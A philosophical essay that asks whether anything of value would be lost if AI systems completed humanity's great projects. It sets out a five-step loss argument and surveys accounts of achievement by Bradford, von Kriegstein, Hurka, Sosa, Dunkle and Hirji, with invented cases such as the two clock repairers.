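# Human achievement and AI: does it matter whether humanity does great things itself?

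## The question, and the argument that something would be lost

People value things they have done as well as results. In the philosophy of value, an achievement is a result together with the difficult and competent activity that produced it, and the usual example is climbing a mountain. Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay reached the summit of Everest in 1953 after weeks of climbing. A tourist who got there by helicopter would reach the same summit and see the same view. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a post about her book *Achievement*, counts the climb as a great achievement and the flight as hardly one at all.

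The French test pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest on 14 May 2005 and stayed for 3 minutes and 50 seconds, according to *On top of the world* (2025) by the FAI, the federation that keeps aviation records. He flew in winds of 93 km/h and a temperature of −33 °C, in a machine that his team had stripped to a single seat. Landing there was itself a feat of flying, so the philosophers' example only works with a passenger, who reaches the summit without doing anything to get there.

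Humanity could end up in a similar position with its largest undertakings: science, moral progress and the settlement of space. AI already does some of this work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with the AI model Claude. If AI systems finished the rest and people enjoyed the results, would anything of value be missing because people had not done it themselves?

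### Nozick's result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a closely related case using three imaginary devices. The best known, the experience machine, gives a person floating in a tank any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, and the person cannot tell that it is not happening. Nozick expected people to refuse a lifetime in the tank. He argued that they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain sort of person, which nobody in a tank is.

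He then imagined machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, but he thought that surely one would not use it and then plug into the tank. He suggested that perhaps people also want to make a difference in the world. So he imagined a result machine, which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced and add to any joint effort whatever that user would have contributed.

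In this last case the novel is real and strangers can read it. All the user lacks is having written it. Nozick spent a single sentence on the device, then said that what disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us." He suggested that perhaps people want to live, as an active verb, in contact with reality. He also asked in passing why people want to do things rather than merely experience them, but he did not answer. Theories of achievement are one attempt to do so.

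An AI that finished humanity's projects would be much like Nozick's result machine, but for the whole species. Nozick's machine produces only what its user would have produced anyway, whereas a capable AI might cure diseases that its users would never have cured, so the gains could be much greater.

### Product and process, final and instrumental value

People often care about both the product of an activity, which is its result, and the process that leads to it. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan gives the example of two professionals playing Go, an ancient Asian board game. The product is the record of their game, which other players study for its beauty and strategy. Karlan also finds value in the playing itself, which requires the players to refine their reasoning.

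Mountain climbing is in one way a misleading example, because its product is worth so little. Bradford holds that being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, so whatever makes the climb worthwhile has to come from the climb. Science is different, since a vaccine is worth having however it came about. A reviewer of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a closer case. One person learns a great deal by writing a dissertation, and another gets the same knowledge from a magic pill. Both now have something valuable, but the reviewer thinks the person who wrote the dissertation also has a value that no pill could provide. This is achievement value, the value an accomplishment has because of how and by whom it was done, beyond the value of its product.

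Achievement value is supposed to be a kind of final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, whereas instrumental value is the value a thing has for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions, starting with why it is good to help people in need. It is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, which means it is good for its own sake.

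Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that a thing's history can give it final value, or value for its own sake, even if the thing itself would be the same with a different history. People may value an original work of art for its own sake because it is the original and not a copy, which is a fact about its relation to the artist that inspecting the canvas alone would not settle. If this is right, two proofs that match line by line could differ in final value because a person worked out one and a machine produced the other, though the argument does not show that they do.

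The distinction also sets aside many worries about AI. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without explaining why the answer is correct. They give several reasons for people to go on doing science anyway. One is instrumental, since a society that no longer understands its own technology cannot notice or repair its mistakes. They accept that this reason would weigh less if people could verify that AI was reliable and shared their aims. Another reason, that understanding is a cognitive achievement and valuable in its own right, would weigh just as much as before. Only this second kind of reason is at issue here, so the question remains even if AI is as safe and accurate as anybody could wish.

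### Tool, partner, substitute

How much of the doing is left to people depends on the role that AI plays.

- **Tool.** People do the decisive work with AI's help. In *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), for example, a mathematician who has already written a manuscript uploads it and has the AI look for inconsistencies.
- **Partner.** People and AI share the decisive work. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), researchers describe how they formulated and proved several theorems together with several AI assistants. The people set the direction and checked every step.
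- **Substitute.** People leave the decisive work to AI. Karlan imagines a field of science in which a neural network makes all the significant discoveries, and the human beings who still work there maintain the networks.

The decisive work in a project is not always the most laborious. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020) describe two ways of making a car. In one, engineers design the car and robots assemble it. In the other, a machine-learning algorithm designs the car and people assemble it. People do more physical work in the second case, but on Danaher and Nyholm's account they have given up the creative and intellectual part of the job and kept the grunt work.

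The roles also don't stay fixed. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), written by a physicist, predicts that AI will first learn to use researchers' instruments, then take on routine tasks, and may eventually cross a threshold from tool to collaborator. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) describe a further shift, in which researchers turn from creators into curators who remain responsible for the work but lose intellectual ownership of it. AI can therefore end up as a substitute for researchers without anyone deciding to hand a science over to it.

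"Completion by AI" here means the extreme case in which AI does the decisive work of a human project and people benefit from the result.

### The loss argument

The case for thinking that completion by AI would cost something has five steps.

1. Achieving something takes the achiever's own difficult and competent activity.
2. Achieving something is valuable over and above the value of the product.
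3. Humanity as a whole can be an achiever.
4. When AI does the decisive work of a project, humanity is not the achiever.
5. Nothing else makes up for the value that is then missing.

Therefore a future in which AI completes humanity's great projects lacks a value that it could have had.

Bradford's work covers steps 1 and 2, which apply to achievers of any kind, including a solitary climber. Step 3 extends the argument from individuals to the species. Without it, the argument would show a loss only for the particular scientists and explorers whom AI had put out of work. People often take step 3 for granted in ordinary talk. After watching a documentary about the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, the philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that the outcome "did not feel like a win for humanity," unlike the defeat of a disease or the first Moon landing (quoted in Danaher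 and Nyholm). The contrast makes sense only if humanity itself can win. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) similarly describes projects that one generation takes over from another, and suggests that human extinction would be bad partly because it would leave them incomplete.

Step 4 applies step 1 to machines. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an "achievement gap", which occurs when a machine produces something valuable and no human can claim it as an achievement. They had workplaces in mind, and they modelled the idea on the "responsibility gap" in AI ethics, where a machine does harm and it is hard to find anyone to blame.

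Step 5 is needed because people who lose one kind of achievement may find another. Someone who can no longer be the first to climb a mountain might take up the violin. If people in the AI-run future had other achievements of equal worth, the total worth of their achievements might be no lower.

Since the conclusion follows from the steps, anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake, will reject step 2. A person who thinks "humanity" is just a word for a great many individuals will probably reject step 3. Others will reject step 4 on the grounds that people built the AI, so its discoveries belong to humanity as much as a telescope's belong to astronomers. Those who expect people to go on composing, competing and raising children as successfully as before will dispute step 5.

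The conclusion compares two futures that have the same products, including theorems, just institutions and settled planets, but differ in who did the decisive work. The argument therefore covers only projects that people could eventually have finished by themselves.

### Achieving and governing

Who accomplishes things is a different question from who is in charge, though the two are easy to confuse. Humans could be in charge while AI accomplishes great things, and they could also accomplish great things themselves under AI's control.

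If a parliament had Heidari and Mohseni's oracle, citizens could debate which diseases matter most, their representatives could vote, the oracle would return a vaccine, and the parliament would decide who gets it first. These people would govern themselves as fully as any people ever have, but they would have accomplished nothing in medicine, and none of them could explain why the vaccine works.

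Danaher and Nyholm give the example of an amateur who is forced at gunpoint to run a marathon. They think coercion can reduce the credit a person deserves, but they judge that finishing the race would still be a significant achievement, given the effort it must have required.

Heidari and Mohseni separate the two concerns in their test for when scientists may delegate work to AI. One part covers whether people still understand the science, and the other whether they still direct it. They argue for human direction by analogy with voting. Even if an AI could predict exactly who would win an election, they argue, the country would still have to hold it, because a winner's authority rests on the citizens' own debate and ballots. This argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even in a society that had never achieved anything. A constitution that kept every important decision in human hands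 would not by itself answer the argument that something would be lost.

### What the argument leaves open

A person can accept all five steps and still want AI to cure cancer tomorrow. Bradford says that obligations to other people often give stronger reasons than achievement does, and she does not hold that achievement is the most important value. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Danaher, 2017) explains Bradford's view with the example of a researcher who ignores all earlier studies, refuses all funding, and so finds a cure for cancer years late. The extra difficulty may add something to the achievement, but this is still the wrong way to look for a cure, because curing cancer is worth more than achieving the cure.

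Step 5 is consistent with this, even though a cure for cancer would seem to make up for a great deal. In that step, "makes up for" means only supplying achievement value from another source, the way the violin might replace the mountain. Health, safety and knowledge are goods of other kinds. A future rich in them could be far better on the whole than one in which people had struggled on alone, and still lack the value that the argument describes.

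## Difficulty and competence: what makes something an achievement

The loss argument starts from the claim that an achievement requires difficult and competent activity by the achiever. Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) defends that claim in the most detail. Later writers mostly agree with her that many successes are not achievements, but they disagree about what those successes lack. The disagreement matters here because, on a loose enough definition, people might count as achievers even when a machine had done nearly everything.

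### Bradford's definition

In Bradford's account, an achievement is a process that ends in a product. The process must be someone's activity, it must be difficult, and it must competently cause the product. The philosopher von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, gives the reason for each condition. People credit achievements to someone, and an acorn's growth into an oak is nobody's doing. Most of the small things a person does in a day are too easy to count. A windfall doesn't count either, because the person who receives it didn't competently cause it.

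The product of an achievement does not have to be good. A clever art theft counts, and Bradford accepts that even an atrocity can be an achievement in this purely descriptive sense, which leaves open whether the achievement has any value.

Bradford needs the competence condition to rule out cases like winning the lottery. In *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements*, the winner gets the prize by going to the shop and buying a ticket, and winning is extremely hard to do, but no skill of the winner's brought it about. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, gives the example of an archer who attempts a difficult shot and shoots badly, but the wind pushes the arrow onto the bull's-eye. She has hit a target that is hard to hit, but few people would call it an achievement.

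### Difficulty as effort

Bradford thinks an activity is difficult because of the effort it takes, and that complex tasks are usually difficult only because they usually take effort. Von Kriegstein reports Bradford's counterexamples to the view that complexity is a separate source of difficulty. A conversation in one's native language is very complex but perfectly easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is simple but difficult.

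Measuring difficulty by total effort would give strange results. Even watching mindless television takes a little effort, and enough hours of it would add up to more than an hour of flat-out work. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) describes the two thresholds that Bradford uses to avoid this. Effort counts only above a certain intensity, roughly the point where people start calling an activity effortful. The amount of this intense effort must also be sufficiently greater than the average for that class of activity, so a board game can be difficult with far less exertion than a marathon.

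But any activity belongs to many classes, and von Kriegstein objects that the verdict then depends on which class the person judging has in mind. An ordinary marathon takes no more effort than the average marathon, but much more than the average Sunday outing. It would be odd if whether the runner achieved something depended on which of these a spectator was thinking of.

Bradford also argues that difficulty is relative to the agent. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it is one for Bradford's character Jim, who has only one arm. Learning to drive is an achievement, but an ordinary drive afterwards is not. Climbing Everest seems difficult in itself only because people tacitly have human climbers in mind, and one can imagine aliens who would stroll up it.

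### Difficulty as the chance of failing

If difficulty is effort, and effort is relative to the person, then anyone who tries equally hard does something equally difficult. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, calls this view "oddly egalitarian". He compares his own football with Lionel Messi's. Messi does more difficult things on the pitch every week, and that is part of why his achievements are greater. But if both men are trying as hard as they can, what they do is equally difficult by Bradford's measure. She could answer that Messi's years of training were hard. Von Kriegstein replies that there is bound to be a mediocre player in the lower semi-professional leagues who trained just as hard.

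Effort and difficulty also differ in ordinary cases. Carrying furniture downstairs takes a lot of effort, but most adults who try it succeed. Olympic dives have official difficulty ratings, and harder dives do not always take more exertion, since a diver may already be concentrating fully on the easier ones. In another of von Kriegstein's examples, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task is more exhausting, but the mother's is more difficult, even though she would have played just as hard anyway.

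Von Kriegstein keeps Bradford's notion of difficulty, which he renames "hardness", and proposes a second kind, on which an activity is difficult to the degree that an adult of average abilities would be likely to fail at it. He suspects that the greatest achievements are difficult in both ways. On his view, winning the lottery is difficult, whereas Bradford thinks it is merely improbable. He can call it difficult without counting it as an achievement, because the competence condition already excludes it.

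Von Kriegstein admits that his proposal needs some repair. The average person could not buy a very expensive car, yet a rich child who buys one has done nothing difficult. So he wants to treat wealth as making a task easier, and talent as letting a person do more difficult things. Without that distinction, one could argue that Messi's talent makes his goals easy and therefore not great achievements.

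Dunkle worries about how the two kinds of difficulty would combine when comparing achievements. He prefers a single scale, on which a task is difficult if it would take the average competitor more effort than a typical task of that sort. The achiever's own effort doesn't count. If a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before starting an essay, writing it will be much harder for him, but the essay is no greater an achievement. On Bradford's measure, it would sometimes have to count as a greater one.

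### What competence takes

Bradford holds that an agent causes something competently when she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about. On her measure, as von Kriegstein (2019) describes it in *Succeeding Competently*, a belief has more weight the more of the causal chain it covers, so a driver's belief that his route will get him home counts for more than his belief that pressing his foot down will move the pedal. An agent's degree of competence is the total weight of the justified true beliefs she has, divided by the total weight of those she could have had. How much is enough depends on the activity, and tying shoes takes less understanding than building a robot.

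Bradford's example is Rudy, a good driver who thinks that his car runs on AA batteries. She holds that he drives competently, but that he would be a more competent driver if he knew how the engine worked. Von Kriegstein objects that this knowledge might make Rudy a better mechanic but would not help him drive home. He adds the example of Rudy's friend Ben, who knows everything there is to know about cars and roads but has never sat in a car. Ben has all the relevant justified true beliefs, but he is not a competent driver. Both objections seem right, although Bradford allows that an account of competence in terms of know-how or understanding might do better than one in terms of beliefs.

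The philosopher Thomas Hurka also models competence on knowledge. In lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) treated achievement and knowledge as parallel compounds of simpler elements, which for knowledge are traditionally justification, truth and belief. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's report on the lectures, he gives weight to how varied, precise and structured the means to an achievement are, so he treats complexity as more important than Bradford does. In his earlier book *Perfectionism* (1993), he guards against luck by requiring that a person have a justified belief that she will reach each goal.

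Rudy passes that test and Ben fails it, as they should. But von Kriegstein imagines Karl, an excellent philosopher with a low opinion of himself, who never believes he will finish his doctorate but ends up among the best students in his programme. Hurka could reply that Karl would have been justified in expecting to succeed. Von Kriegstein then imagines Karl's cousin Carla, who is just as able but has heard only discouragement from senior philosophers, so her evidence does point to failure. If she persists and gets the degree, it is still an achievement. Von Kriegstein argues that Hurka has the explanation backwards. Being good at something justifies people in expecting to succeed, so the expectation cannot be what makes them good at it.

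The philosopher Ernest Sosa calls an attempt accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it shows competence, and apt if it succeeds *because* it was competent. In an interview, 3:16 AM's *The virtue epistemologist*, he says that the success of an apt attempt manifests the agent's competence. A review of his book *Epistemic Explanations* gives the example of an archer who shoots skilfully, but one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Her shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Bradford excludes the same case by requiring that the activity competently cause the product, not just that it be competent and cause the product.

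Sosa also uses this scheme to explain knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's competence. This conflicts with Bradford's account, because if competence consists in knowledge, defining knowledge as a kind of achievement would be circular.

An ability is a fairly stable disposition to succeed, and von Kriegstein doubts that achievement requires one. He aims the objection at John Greco, who defends a view close to Sosa's. Ricky, a baseball pitcher who usually falls apart under pressure, throws three excellent curveballs in a desperate situation and strikes the batter out. He has no reliable ability to do this, yet the strikeout seems to be his achievement. Von Kriegstein therefore requires that the agent's actions on the occasion make success likely, and that she perform them for that reason. The second condition excludes Tony, an event manager who wants to rescue his friend's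 business and orders ten thousand litres of beer from a brewery without knowing that his friend owns it. His order makes the rescue likely, but that isn't why he places it.

Unlikely successes are hard for this account to explain. In a race between four equally good runners, nobody's running makes victory likely, but winning is still an achievement. Von Kriegstein treats competence as a matter of degree, so difficulty can make up for the winner's lower competence. Bradford also counts winning such a race as an achievement, along with the development of penicillin, which owed a good deal to luck. She therefore refuses to define competence as reliability.

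Dunkle would drop the competence condition. He discusses a treasure-hunter who follows a dowsing rod through a desert and stumbles on treasure. On his account the wandering adds nothing, but the discovery is a valuable achievement if the average treasure-hunter would have needed unusual effort to find that treasure. This is hard to accept, and it seems to imply that the helicopter passenger on Everest has a valuable achievement too, having used an odd method to get somewhere the average climber reaches only with great effort. Dunkle could say that flying there is a different class of activity from climbing, but then dowsing is presumably a different class from searching records and digging. Some form of competence condition therefore looks necessary.

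### One clock, two repairers

An invented example shows how much the accounts differ. Omar, a clockmaker, and Ines, a beginner, each repair a copy of the same broken clock.

Suppose there are 20 equally important things to know about how the repair works. Omar knows 18 of them (90%) and Ines knows 8 (40%), and 30% is enough for competence. Omar puts in half an hour of intense effort and Ines 25 hours, and both clocks end up working. The average repairer puts 6 hours of intense effort into a typical clock and would put 10 into this one. Given what each does, Omar has a 95% chance of success and Ines 30%. An average adult would have a 5% chance.

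| Account | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford | Not an achievement for him, since half an hour is well below the average of 6 | An achievement, since 25 hours is far above average and 40% understanding is enough |
| Hurka | Passes, since he had good reason to expect success | Fails, since she had no good reason to expect it |
| Sosa | Apt, since the success manifests his skill | Apt only if succeeding 3 times in 10 counts as skill at repairing clocks |
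| von Kriegstein | Difficult, since 19 in 20 adults would fail, and very competent | Equally difficult, also hard for her, but much less competent |
| Dunkle | An achievement, since the clock needs 10 hours where a typical one needs 6 | Exactly the same achievement |

Bradford and Hurka reach opposite conclusions about both Ines and Omar. Von Kriegstein's account comes closest to what most people would probably say, which is that both achieved something, but Omar's work was better and Ines put more effort into hers. However, the account does not settle whose achievement was greater.

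### The virtuoso who hardly tries

Omar's case is a mild version of a well-known problem for Bradford. In her example, the violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's complex caprices flawlessly and without effort, so by her definition the performance is not an achievement for him. She softens this by saying that it is still an achievement relative to talented violinists in general, who would find it difficult. Von Kriegstein replies that none of those violinists gave the performance, so if it was an achievement at all, it was Heifetz's.

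One could defend the effort requirement by saying that Heifetz's achievement was becoming a violinist who could play like that. Dunkle has a good reply. He imagines two painters, Helga and Liam, with identical careers and working habits. One year Helga, working calmly and with less effort than usual, paints a picture that starts a new movement, and Liam does not. Helga has achieved more, even though they put the same work into becoming the painters they are.

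Karlan describes a case with no training at all. His "SwamPerlman" is a variation on Swampman, a creature from a philosophical thought experiment who springs into existence fully formed in a swamp. SwamPerlman appears with the abilities of a virtuoso violinist three seconds before going on stage, and plays a Paganini concerto perfectly without ever having practised or struggled. Karlan thinks the performance is still a real achievement, and concludes that achievement does not require difficulty.

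The case does weaken the idea that achievers must exert themselves. Whether it shows that difficulty is unnecessary depends on who the task must be difficult for, because nearly everyone else would still fail at the concerto. SwamPerlman is also quite different from the lottery winner, because although he was lucky to have the skill, the skill produced the music. Messi did not earn his talent either, and no account of competence counts that against his goals. The case is harder for Bradford's account, since it is unclear whether someone three seconds old could have the *justified* beliefs about bowing that it requires.

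Some of the disagreement may be about the word "effort". In *Effort and Achievement* (2016), von Kriegstein argues that philosophers of achievement have used substantially different notions of it and talked past each other. He cites research on "flow", a state of complete absorption that athletes sometimes describe, in which they expend a great deal of effort although the performance seems to happen by itself. Heifetz made no effort if the word means a feeling of strain, but he may have made plenty if it means the physical and mental resources he used. SwamPerlman's missing years of practice still count against the requirement, but the second meaning makes the concert itself a less clear case of effortless success.

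*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2019) more radically drops great effort as the test. It defines an achievement as an activity that fully exercises any of a range of human capacities, of which the will is only one. Heifetz and Helga then qualify without further argument.

The first step of the loss argument therefore needs rewording, because achievers do not always have to find the thing difficult themselves. A safer version is that an achievement requires the achiever's own competent activity in doing something that people in general find hard or would probably fail at. The loss argument works just as well with this weaker version. Heifetz and SwamPerlman struggle little or not at all, but they meet the requirement because they play every note, whereas the passenger in the helicopter does no climbing and so does not meet it.

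### Difficult for whom, when the achiever is a group?

"People in general" covers a very wide range of ability. Von Kriegstein remarks in *Effort and Achievement* that proving a given theorem is more difficult for him than it was for the mathematician John Nash, but also that Nash proved more difficult theorems. If a group that includes them both proves a theorem, it is not obvious which of these facts to use in judging how difficult the proof was.

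Counting only the effort of the members who did the work implies, oddly, that the more gifted they were, the less the group achieved. Adding up everyone's effort brings back the television problem, with many people in place of many hours. A hundred thousand volunteers who each spend an undemanding hour typing up old parish records could outscore one mathematician's seven years on a proof. Bradford's intensity threshold would block that, but only by counting the volunteers' contribution as zero, and a completed archive of a whole country's records is surely some achievement.

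Von Kriegstein's comparison with an average adult does not have this problem, but it is too coarse to measure difficulty in science. An average adult would almost certainly fail both to write a routine doctoral thesis in physics and to discover general relativity, so both count as about as difficult as anything can be. Von Kriegstein leaves open whether the average adult is the right comparison.

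A better measure of difficulty considers only the people who were equipped to try and did. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem, a seventeenth-century statement about whole numbers, for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. Those failures make the theorem difficult for mathematicians as a group, regardless of how tired Wiles was at the end or how little the rest of the population could have helped. This measure also keeps what is sound in von Kriegstein's proposal, that difficulty shows in how often attempts fail.

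The method needs a record of attempts, and some projects have none because they are the first of their kind. For an achiever without rivals, Dunkle suggests a comparison with the achiever's own past. He imagines the sprinter Usain Bolt breaking his own record so often that every other runner gives up the event. The only useful question would then be how much effort Bolt's latest time would have taken his earlier self. A group could make the same comparison with its own past, but it would have to choose the date carefully. Nobody could fly from London to New York in 1900, so measured against that year, every passenger flight on the route today would count as a major achievement.

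## Why achieving might be valuable in itself

The second step of the loss argument is that achieving something has value beyond that of the product. Bradford calls the opposing view, that an achievement is worth exactly as much as what it produces, the Simple Product view. If it is true, nothing is lost when an AI completes the work, because a cure for cancer is the same cure whether a person or an AI finds it.

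### The view that only the product matters

On the Simple Product view, a climber who could have taken a helicopter up Everest wasted her effort. A defender can answer that the climb itself is the valuable product, since it displays tenacity, strength and courage. According to *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Bradford replies that anyone who explains the climb's value this way is really appealing to its difficulty. The defender could also deny that climbing Everest is worth much, which is harder to refute.

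Bradford's best-known case therefore compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good novels. Smith has the usual trouble, including writer's block and months of work that he ends up not using. Jones has all of this too, but his house also burns down with several months' work inside, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from severe depression. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is better. Since the novels are equally good, the difference has to come from the process, and the two processes differ only in that Jones's was harder.

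The house fire complicates this case, because it was not part of writing the novel. Hassan distinguishes the difficulty that belongs to a task from the difficulty that gets in its way. Tennis players with terrible racquets on a rundown court have a harder match, but they don't seem to deserve extra admiration for it. Weightlifters make their sport harder by adding weight to the bar, but a lifter who numbed some of his fingers first probably would not achieve any more by doing so. If Hassan is right, people who admire Jones may be admiring how he coped with a dreadful year, which is a different accomplishment from the novel.

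The loss argument needs a different comparison, between someone who writes a good novel and someone who gets an equally good one without doing anything. Dunkle describes a thought experiment of Bradford's that comes closer. In her utopia, people can have everything they need at the touch of a button, and a pill relieves boredom. Bradford expects that they would still seek out challenges. Since they wouldn't need the challenges to get anything else, she concludes that difficult activity must be worth choosing for its own sake. A sceptic could attribute the choice to habits people formed in a world where effort was usually useful. Still, the prediction is plausible, and on the Simple Product view everyone in the utopia who took up a challenge would be making a mistake.

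### Will, reason and organic unity

It is odd that difficulty should be good, since people mostly try to avoid it. In a later paper, *Failure*, Bradford asks which theory of the good life could explain it. Hedonists can point to the pleasure of finishing something hard, but it is far from clear that every worthwhile achievement brings more pleasure than pain, and a hedonist cannot distinguish achieving something from merely seeming to. People who think a good life consists in getting what you want can treat an achievement as a desire that was hard to satisfy. But that doesn't explain why the difficulty adds value, and Bradford is inclined to think that achievements can be valuable even for someone who never wanted them. Philosophers who define a good life by a list of good things can add achievement to it, but that doesn't explain why achievement belongs there.

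Bradford prefers perfectionism, the view that exercising characteristic human capacities is good in itself. According to von Kriegstein, she holds that for a capacity to count, nearly everyone must exercise it, more or less unavoidably, and it must seem worth exercising. Almost all perfectionists since Aristotle have agreed that reason counts. Bradford adds the will, which includes the ability to exert effort. She also holds that an achievement must be difficult and competently done, so it exercises both the will, through its difficulty, and reason, through its competence.

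Bradford also holds that an achievement is an "organic unity", a whole that is worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose a woman spends an exhausting hour every morning carrying stones from one end of a field to the other and back, and solves logic puzzles in the evening. Her neighbour exercises will and reason to the same degree by building a dry-stone wall, where each stone has to fit the ones around it. On Bradford's theory the neighbour's activity is worth more, because she uses her effort and thought together to produce one result.

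Every achievement has this kind of value, which Bradford calls its essential value. A good product can add to an achievement's total value. *Not Always Worth the Effort* gives the example of two songwriters, Taylor and Katy, who work equally hard. Their achievements have the same essential value, even though Taylor is far more talented and millions of people love her songs, while Katy's are mediocre.

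If an AI proves a famous theorem, people still get the theorem. On Bradford's theory, they miss the essential value of proving it, but they could get just as much of that value from a set of unimportant puzzles that took as much effort and competence. The theory therefore supports the loss argument's claim that something would be missing, but it gives little reason to think that science matters more in this respect than any other taxing activity.

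Von Kriegstein also has doubts about the foundations of Bradford's account. Bradford assumes perfectionism without arguing for it, and he thinks including the will is more controversial than she suggests. Some readers will agree that the will matters because they are thinking of something like Kant's good will, which people exercise well by choosing in accordance with the moral law. But Bradford compares her idea of the will to Nietzsche's will to power, and on her account any difficult activity exercises it excellently.

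*Failure* changes her theory in a way that bears on AI. According to her book, a failed attempt that was difficult and competent still counts as an achievement and is valuable as one. The paper adds that capacities have purposes. The purpose of practical reason is to attain ends, so attaining an end has some value beyond the value of trying, though she is inclined to think that trying still counts for more. On her view, failure is also bad in itself, but not every lack of success is a failure. In her example, Frida, an elite runner, aims to place in the women's race and not to do any worse. Frida fails if she comes seventh, but if a tornado stops the race, she has neither succeeded nor failed.

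If an AI proves a conjecture that a mathematician has worked on for years, then on this theory those years keep most of their value. Whether she has failed depends on her aim. If she wanted to prove it first and dreaded coming second, she has failed as Frida did. If she only wanted to find a proof, she is more like a runner whose race the officials called off.

### Evil achievements

If difficult, competent activity is always good in itself, then planning a successful atrocity is good in that respect. Von Kriegstein's review describes several responses to this problem that Bradford considers.

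Bradford could make the value conditional, so that an achievement with a bad product has no value as an achievement. Many philosophers treat pleasure in evil things this way. But then an elaborate practical joke would have no value as an achievement either, which she finds "schoolmarmish". Or she could weigh the harm an achievement does against the skill and effort behind it. If a crime's harm counts for −30 and its skill and effort count for +50, the crime comes out good overall, at +20. She could also subtract perhaps 25 for the vice of pursuing an evil aim, which brings the total to −5. But a crime with enough skill and effort to count for +60 would come out good again, at +5, and Bradford thinks this is still too much to accept.

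In her own solution, the process keeps its positive value, and the badness of the vice belongs to the combination of process and product. This doesn't change the total value, though, and she admits that an evil achievement could still be good on the whole, which she calls "the one funny bullet to bite". Von Kriegstein reasonably asks why she worked so hard to avoid very similar conclusions.

How much the problem matters depends on how large achievement value is. If it is tiny compared with the value of people's lives, no crime that anyone could actually commit would be good overall. But then the loss from completion by AI would also be tiny compared with the lives that AI might save. Someone who wants to argue that the loss is large does better with the conditional view, perhaps a version in which only seriously evil products cancel the value of an achievement, so that the practical jokers'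 achievements could still have value.

### The poets William and Judith

The philosopher Sukaina Hirji accepts perfectionism but thinks Bradford relies too much on the will. Her counterexample in *Not Always Worth the Effort* comes from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, are equally gifted poets. William goes to grammar school and then to London, where he explores the theatre and writes enduring classics. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores, discourages her from writing and marries her off against her will. She pieces together an education from her brother's books and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper.

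If Judith struggled more than William did, then on Bradford's theory her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than the much better poems she would have written in an easier life. Hirji finds this a strange result for a perfectionist, because Judith's tragedy is that she never became the poet she could have been.

Bradford can reply that William's poems have enormous literary value, which may be what people respond to when they rank his achievement higher, and that it is deeply impressive that Judith wrote anything at all. Hirji therefore changes the case so that they struggle equally. William's effort goes into revising his lines, while much of Judith's goes into finding the time to write and convincing herself that writing isn't a trivial distraction. Even if their achievements are worth the same, his is creative and hers is largely psychological. Bradford's theory counts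 only the amount of effort, so it misses what Judith lost because of her circumstances.

By Hirji's own definition, an achievement must be a competent activity that tests the limit of one of the agent's capacities. Her candidates for these capacities are theoretical reason, practical reason, creativity, physical ability and the will. People can fully exercise some of these only if they produce the right result. In one of her examples, a jealous colleague contaminates a talented scientist's samples, so the scientist never finds the cure she was looking for and, however hard she worked, does not fully express her ability. In other cases, ease is a sign of perfection. Aristotle ranked the person who does the right thing gladly above the person who has to force himself. Hirji thinks the two novelists achieve equally as writers, but that Jones achieves more in strength of will.

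On Hirji's account, there is often no answer to who achieved more overall, and she admits that "testing the limits" of a capacity is vague. But her account makes better sense than Bradford's of what AI might take from people. A mathematician who cannot discover anything new because AI got there first is a little like Judith, since both have an ability that their circumstances keep them from fully using. The likeness would be weak while plenty of theorems were left to prove, but much stronger if AI had already proved every theorem within human reach.

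### Good for the achiever

Bradford's book and Hirji's paper are about what makes achievements valuable, and Hirji leaves open how this relates to well-being. Other philosophers ask how achieving something makes a person's life go better.

Dunkle thinks an artist's life is better for having created a beautiful and original work even if a studio fire destroys it immediately. He thinks the benefit depends only on how hard the task would be for an average competitor. Schopenhauer held that every obstacle to getting what one wants is painful, but Dunkle replies that the strain of writing is very unlike a headache. No one would expect an artist to regret an ambitious success because it had been hard. If someone offered her an easier project with the same pay and acclaim, it isn't clear that she would take it.

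Dunkle's account has an odd implication if AI systems count as competitors. Suppose a theorem would take the average mathematician 1,000 hours of effort, while a typical theorem takes 200. The difference of 800 hours makes proving it a valuable achievement. Now add 99 AI systems for every mathematician, and suppose they exert no effort. The averages fall to 10 and 2 hours, a difference of only 8. A person who proved the theorem would have achieved almost nothing, although she had worked as hard as before. Dunkle can avoid this because he compares only actual persons, living or historical, but that works only as long as AI systems are not persons.

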